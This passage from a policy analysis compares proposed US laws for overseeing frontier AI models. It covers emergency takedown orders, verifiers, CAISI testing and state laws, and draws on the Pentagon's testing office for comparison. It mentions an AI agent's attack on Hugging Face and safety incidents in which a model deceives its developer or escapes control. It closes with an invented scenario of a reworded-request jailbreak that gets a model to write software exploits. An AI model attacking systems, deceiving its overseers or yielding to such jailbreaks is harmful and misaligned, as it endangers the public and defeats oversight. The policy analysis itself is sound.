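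The Secretary can act with or without a referral. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and the Secretary can issue it before any technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding with its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order also requires a technical assessment that applies those methods.

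The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, and except on constitutional grounds, courts cannot review the order until a final one follows.

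This is a serious weakness. If the Secretary withdrew a provisional order after eighteen days, the length of time the June controls lasted, there might be no hearing, and there would be no final order to challenge in court. A developer in Anthropic's position might never find out whether the evidence had been good enough.

Supporters can reply that a judge may act too slowly in an emergency, and that the developer would still be much better off than Anthropic was in June. The order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Congress would get a copy within three days. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The order could be narrower than the June letter, for example by restricting only certain users or only versions without a specified safeguard.

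The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. BIS might still be able to send a letter like Lutnick's if it again cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence and argued that this was a different ground. The developer could sue at once, and the judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the department's real reason.

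Critics also object that the developer hires the verifier. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers, but developers could choose a lenient one, as they could under California's SB 813. The bill has some good protections against this. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of a verifier that passes inadequate models, unless the verifier had warned of the failure and recommended an adequate fix. The verifier is also immune from most lawsuits, which should make it more willing to report problems, though this would protect careless verifiers too.

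The bill would also stop states from regulating frontier developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as California's and New York's. The clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the largest would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Some state duties would therefore end at least several months before the federal ones began. Congress could easily close this gap by delaying the clause.

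The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan (2026), *FRONTIER Act*). In August, after the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But sources told Gold that only a Senate bill still in preparation had a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, are writing that bill.

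### Anthropic's draft

On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). The draft that leaked in October makes blocking a model much harder than that request suggested.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The FRONTIER Act counts its deadline from when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which is better because an evaluator may see the danger weeks before it finishes the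 rest of its work.

To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A bad test result would be evidence, but the judge could give it no more weight than any other expert's opinion.

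The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, complained that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model up. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be very unlikely to overlook that harm, but the developer's lawyers could still quote a list that names only the harms of blocking. Anthropic would lose nothing by adding the harm of leaving the model up.

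Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department couldn't stop this by setting standards, because the draft doesn't let it set any. Only Congress could tighten the rules later. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly prevent this.

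*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the need for a judge. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted to guard it against abuse. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He called the language that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

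Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replied that officials have to take a dangerous model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He accepted that officials could abuse this power, and wanted a formal procedure that a developer could quickly challenge in court. He also pointed out that the evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company, which makes it harder for the department to build its own case.

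The comparison with workplace safety partly addresses Mowshowitz's objection. He notes that under workplace law a judge can grant a temporary order without notifying the employer, so going to court need not take weeks. If Anthropic's draft clearly allowed the same on preliminary evidence, it would be much closer to the FRONTIER Act, though a judge would have to approve the order before it was issued.

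Anthropic's fear of abuse is understandable after June, but the draft wouldn't have prevented what happened then. Cimino wrote that the new power would not replace export controls. BIS could therefore still take a model offline with a letter, while officials worried about a biological weapon would have to convince a judge. That higher standard would be odd, since those officials would have the most direct evidence of a catastrophe.

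### OpenAI's blueprint

The blueprint would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI would examine each model's capabilities and safeguards. It could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

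The blueprint would also give CAISI a statutory deadline, but it doesn't specify the length. If CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Anthropic and OpenAI together launched three models on September 22, 2026. Under the blueprint, the third might have been released untested if CAISI could handle only two at a time.

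Khan proposes giving CAISI a limited extension when it is late, or enough money to keep up. An early House draft implied about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget. She also asks why OpenAI wants to build a network of private assessors when government staff could assess the roughly five leading developers.

The case for OpenAI's design is that no official could suppress a model for political reasons, and developers would still have reason to heed a published warning. A developer that ignored one would look reckless to customers, and a victim's lawyers would use it as evidence in court. OpenAI opposes a blanket safe harbour, so developers could still be held liable. The design is reasonable for moderate harms but, as Khan argues, weak for the worst ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack.

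### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the state laws

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would penalise developers for refusing to have their models tested, but not for poor results. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would report on the dangers it found and, within about a year, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

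The bill sets no passing score, so a developer could cooperate fully, get a terrible result and still release the model. It also sets no time limit for the tests, so a developer might wait a long time if officials decided it hadn't yet complied. In the bill's defence, Congress would choose its permanent rules after seeing real results. The Energy Department is also a sensible place for the work because its weapons laboratories already handle secrets about nuclear and biological dangers. According to Biometric Update, the sponsors consider the bill's attention to extreme scenarios a strength, while the White House warns that heavy regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China.

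California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on the developer's own tests. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report its risk assessments when it releases a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A bad test result therefore has legal consequences mainly when the developer has promised to act on it. Releasing a model above some danger level is a violation if the framework commits the company not to, but the attorney general has little to enforce if the framework is vague.

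New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Both laws put duties only on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, so neither requires an outside tester to report anything.

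### The Pentagon's testing office

None of the four federal proposals has a track record, but the Pentagon has worked for decades with a tester who can delay a decision but not veto it. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because members doubted that the military services would report frankly on weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Secretary of Defense, outside the services' chain of command.

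A major weapon first goes into low-rate production, which supplies enough units for testing. The service that wants the weapon then runs an operational test, in which ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. The director must approve the test plan beforehand. The manufacturer's employees can't take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat. These rules would have helped with the 737 MAX, where Boeing influenced simulator tests during the recertification.

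The director then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether it showed the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if troops can carry out their missions with it, and suitable if it is reliable and they can keep it working. Congress's defence committees receive the same report as the Secretary, who may attach comments but can't edit it. The Pentagon may not make the final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report, but it may then go ahead however bad the findings are.

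The Predator drone went ahead even though the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported in 2001 that it was neither operationally effective nor suitable. Its operators had trouble locating targets precisely, and even rain limited its missions. The Air Force was soon flying armed Predators over Afghanistan. It eventually bought 268 and flew them until 2018.

The Air Force and the director were probably both right. The test measured the drone against the military's requirements, which it didn't meet, but commanders were comparing it with their alternatives, and few other aircraft could watch one place for most of a day without risking a pilot. A veto based on the test would have grounded a very useful aircraft, even though the test was accurate.

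Adverse reports can still influence decisions. In late 2000 the director found that the V-22 Osprey aircraft was effective but not suitable, largely because it was unreliable. The Navy hadn't yet approved full production when another Osprey crashed that December, killing four Marines. The Navy approved it only in 2005, after design changes and new tests.

When the Pentagon's testers are late, full production waits, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let the model be released. The decision on full production of the F-35 fighter slipped from 2019 to March 2024, mostly because the final simulator tests weren't ready. But by then Lockheed Martin had built roughly 1,000 of the aircraft, labeled as low-rate production. An AI developer could similarly call a release to millions of people a "preview", so a law based on the Pentagon's approach would need a firm limit on how many people could use an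 untested system.

The director is also less independent than the reporting rules suggest, because the Defense Secretary can't edit the office's reports but can leave it with too few people to write thorough ones. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its former size. He argued that the office duplicated the services' own testing.

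For AI, the arrangement would require Congress to receive CAISI's unedited report before a model's general release. That would have prevented the uncertainty about what CAISI thought of Fable 5. But Congress would have less power than it has over weapons, because it can refuse to pay for a weapon that tests badly. Private customers pay for frontier models, so Congress could do little about a bad report unless some agency already had the power to act.

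### A narrow jailbreak after a favourable test

Suppose testers report on March 1 that a model's hacking safeguards are strong. On March 4 a security firm finds that a reworded request gets the model to write working exploits for one kind of software flaw. It succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts, while weaker models on public sale manage 15. Nobody knows of an attacker using the trick. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

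Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer wouldn't have to report the jailbreak as a safety incident, because that duty covers stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and a model that deceives its developer. If the verifier heard about the jailbreak and decided its earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer's response and the verifier's opinion of it would reach the Under Secretary within another three weeks. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment immediately.

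The Commerce Secretary could take the model offline on March 4, but only after determining that it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. On this evidence he shouldn't, because the trick works on one kind of flaw and adds 25 successes in 50 attempts to what attackers can already get. The developer should be careful about arguing that attackers have other sources, however, because the bill excludes information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". Matching answers from weaker models wouldn't qualify.

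If the Secretary issued a provisional order anyway and the developer asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have until April 4 to decide. The order would lapse by April 11 unless he replaced it with a final one.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model would almost certainly stay available. The evaluator would have to report only an imminent catastrophic risk, and the department would then have to make its own case to a judge. The judge would see one kind of exploit, no known attacker and many users who would lose the model. But BIS could send an "is informed" letter that afternoon on grounds of diversion, without a test or a judge.

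**Under OpenAI's blueprint**, CAISI could repeat the attack within a day or two and recommend a fix, but only the developer could decide to add a filter or pause access. A fix that changed the model beyond some threshold might require another test, and the blueprint is rightly meant to keep such retests from slowing routine repairs. BIS would presumably keep its export powers here too.

Now suppose that the trick works on nearly every kind of flaw, and by the evening of March 4 a criminal gang is using it to shut down hospitals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order the model offline that night. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to prove the danger to a judge while the attacks continued. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could only urge the developer to act.
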